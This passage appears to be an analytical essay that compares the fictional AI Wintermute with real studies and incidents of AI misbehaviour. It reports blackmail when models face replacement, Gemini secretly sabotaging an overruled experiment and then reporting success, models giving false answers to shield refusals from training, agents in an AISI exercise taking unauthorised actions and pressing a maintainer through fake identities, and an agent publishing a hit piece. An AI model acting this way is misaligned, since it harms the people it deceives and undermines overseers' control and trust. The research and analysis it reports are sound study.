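heise's *Anthropic finds answer* reports the company's claim that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. For Haiku 4.5 itself, this is weak evidence of good behaviour in general, because Anthropic trained it on scenarios similar to the test. The company had trained Sonnet 4.5 in the same way. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter post on the same research, acknowledges that Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more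 often than later models.

Not every developer's models have stopped taking harmful actions in these scenarios. *TrustMI* (2026), a paper from October, tested six openly available models in the same family of scenarios. One of them, Qwen 3.5 27B, took harmful actions in 76 per cent of runs in which it had an explicit goal and faced replacement. The other five took none, but with so few runs, their true rates could be as high as about 13 per cent.

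In July 2026, some of the researchers behind the 2025 study looked for new kinds of failure by placing models in simulated jobs and running each scenario 20 times per model (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*). In one scenario, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on a fictional research project and learned from old messages that the project's leader had overruled its objection to an experiment. It interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In the example they describe most fully, it reported success and admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions. Only one of the other eleven models interfered secretly, and it did so once.

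They warn against ranking models by these figures because they were searching for failures and adjusted the scenario partly by trying it on Gemini. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. In another of their case studies, a model coached a person to disclose confidential information, which seems closer to how Wintermute works.

### How well AI persuades people

Most of these tests measure whether a model will behave badly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether a model can get people to do things. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, or at the University of Oxford. Their preprint, first posted in June and since updated with a September follow-up, covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

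In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who could choose the issues, prepare in advance and win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a conversation about something unrelated did. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger. Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them reduced its lead but did not remove it.

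In a later experiment, people talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser about Save the Children and could then give away any part of a £1 bonus. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI seems to have won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per policy conversation, in replies that averaged almost 300 words and arrived immediately. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The AI in this study mostly supplied more facts, whereas Gibson's Wintermute finds out what will move one particular person, such as a dead girlfriend or a nest of wasps.

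Some of the factual claims were false, but they were about as persuasive as true ones, and people who had heard more of them were hardly more likely to think the speaker had lied. So an AI could mislead people in this way without knowing anything about their weaknesses. The AI's effect on opinion mostly faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months. The participants were also volunteers who had agreed to talk, which makes persuasion easier than it would be with someone who has a reason to refuse.

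### Are the tests contrived?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue goals their makers don't share, is repeating the mistakes of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use sign language, relying on striking anecdotes such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace then recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

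They think AI researchers may be doing something similar with their scenarios. They cite the GPT-4 case and are right on the main points, since the transcript shows that a person suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. Their only error is saying that no transcript is public. They also point out that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model.

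They also object that many studies lack a proper comparison. Suppose a model is told to recommend one dessert, learns that another is better, and wavers between them. Nobody would find this alarming, but the critics argue that many shutdown experiments have the same structure with a more frightening story. They also distrust words like "pretending" and "willing". A good actor can play a gangster who breaks people's legs, but the performance tells us little about what the actor would do at home.

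These are strong objections to treating 96 per cent as a measure of how dangerous Claude Opus 4 was, but weaker objections to the claim that a model can produce a threat without anyone asking for one, which the study supports. The actor comparison is also limited, because an agent with real email can send threats it writes in character to real people. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed significantly more often when its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. This is some evidence against the idea that it was only playing along, although a model's written reasoning does not always reliably show why it acts.

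A newer experiment by Lynch and colleagues includes the kind of comparison that Summerfield and colleagues asked for. Models had to judge whether another AI had followed its instructions. The other AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always "no". When told that a "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Mythos Preview gave the false answer 85.6 per cent of the time. When told this about a "yes" instead, it gave the false answer 16.7 per cent of the time. Only the stated consequence had changed, so that consequence affected how often the model answered falsely. However, the researchers had chosen cases that Claude models tend to care about, and a stricter definition of following instructions lowered the 85.6 per cent rate to 6.7 per cent.

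### Incidents outside simulation

The best reply to the charge that the tests are contrived comes from unscripted events. The most serious occurred at AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues had written their criticism a year earlier. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity exercise. The institute had given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to test the limits of what the models could do. In 10 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

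Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 did something unsanctioned in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others, and later agents used the accounts and materials it left behind.

In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute called this the clearest example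 it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions.

This is close to Wintermute's kind of instrumental manipulation. AISI says the agent acted this way to complete its task and that nobody told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer was relevant only because the agent needed his or her approval to reach a solution.

The incident leaves some criticisms unanswered, however. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, much like a scenario in which blackmail is the only option. But in other runs, agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI also can't tell how far the agent thought the people it was writing to were part of a test. The incident shows that such behaviour can affect people who never agreed to take part, but not how common it is elsewhere.

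An earlier case, in February 2026, happened outside any test. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib, rejected code from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. In AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), he says the agent then published a personal attack to shame him into accepting the code. The post accused him of "gatekeeping".

It is harder to tell how much of this the agent did alone. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, its anonymous operator came forward and called it a "social experiment". He says he neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared, and he apologised. His account is open to doubt. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained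 a lot of human activity presented as the work of AIs.

### Wintermute beside the real cases

| Case | Source of the goal | False identity | Threats | Length of the plan | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wintermute | Probably its designer, Marie-France | Fools a guard with a false face, but Case and Molly usually know who is speaking | Poison sacs, backed by killings | At least twenty years | Achieves the merger |
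| GPT-4, 2023 | The testers' prompt | Claims to be a person with poor eyesight, under a name the testers supplied | None | About an hour of messages | The worker helps, but the CAPTCHA expires |
| Blackmail study, 2025 | The prompt, the threat of replacement, or both | None reported | Exposure of an affair | One simulated episode | Up to 96 per cent of runs include blackmail, but the victim is fictional |
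| Persuasion study, 2026 | The researchers' instructions | Not part of the comparison | None | About 14 minutes per policy conversation | Beats expert humans, but most of the effect fades |
| MJ Rathbun, 2026 | The operator's wish to see it contribute code | None reported, and it presents itself as an AI | Public attack on a critic's reputation | Unclear | The operator apologises |
| AISI incident, 2026 | A cybersecurity exercise | Several invented people | Pressure, but no reported threats | At most four days | The maintainer refuses |

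The largest difference is how long Wintermute keeps to its plan. It hides a key, waits two decades, and then coordinates several people's actions in one night. The AISI incident lasted a few days at most, and later agents could continue the work only because an earlier one had left something for them to find.

Wintermute also has the same goal in every situation. Most of the real systems got their goals from a prompt shortly before they acted, and there is no sign that they kept them afterwards. The models that gave false answers to protect another AI's refusals are a partial exception, because nobody had given them that goal.

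Wintermute succeeds partly because it makes sure people have something to lose before it asks them for anything difficult. The fake identities gave the software maintainer no comparable reason to give in. The models in the blackmail study did have compromising information about the executive, but the researchers had planted it in the emails for them to find.
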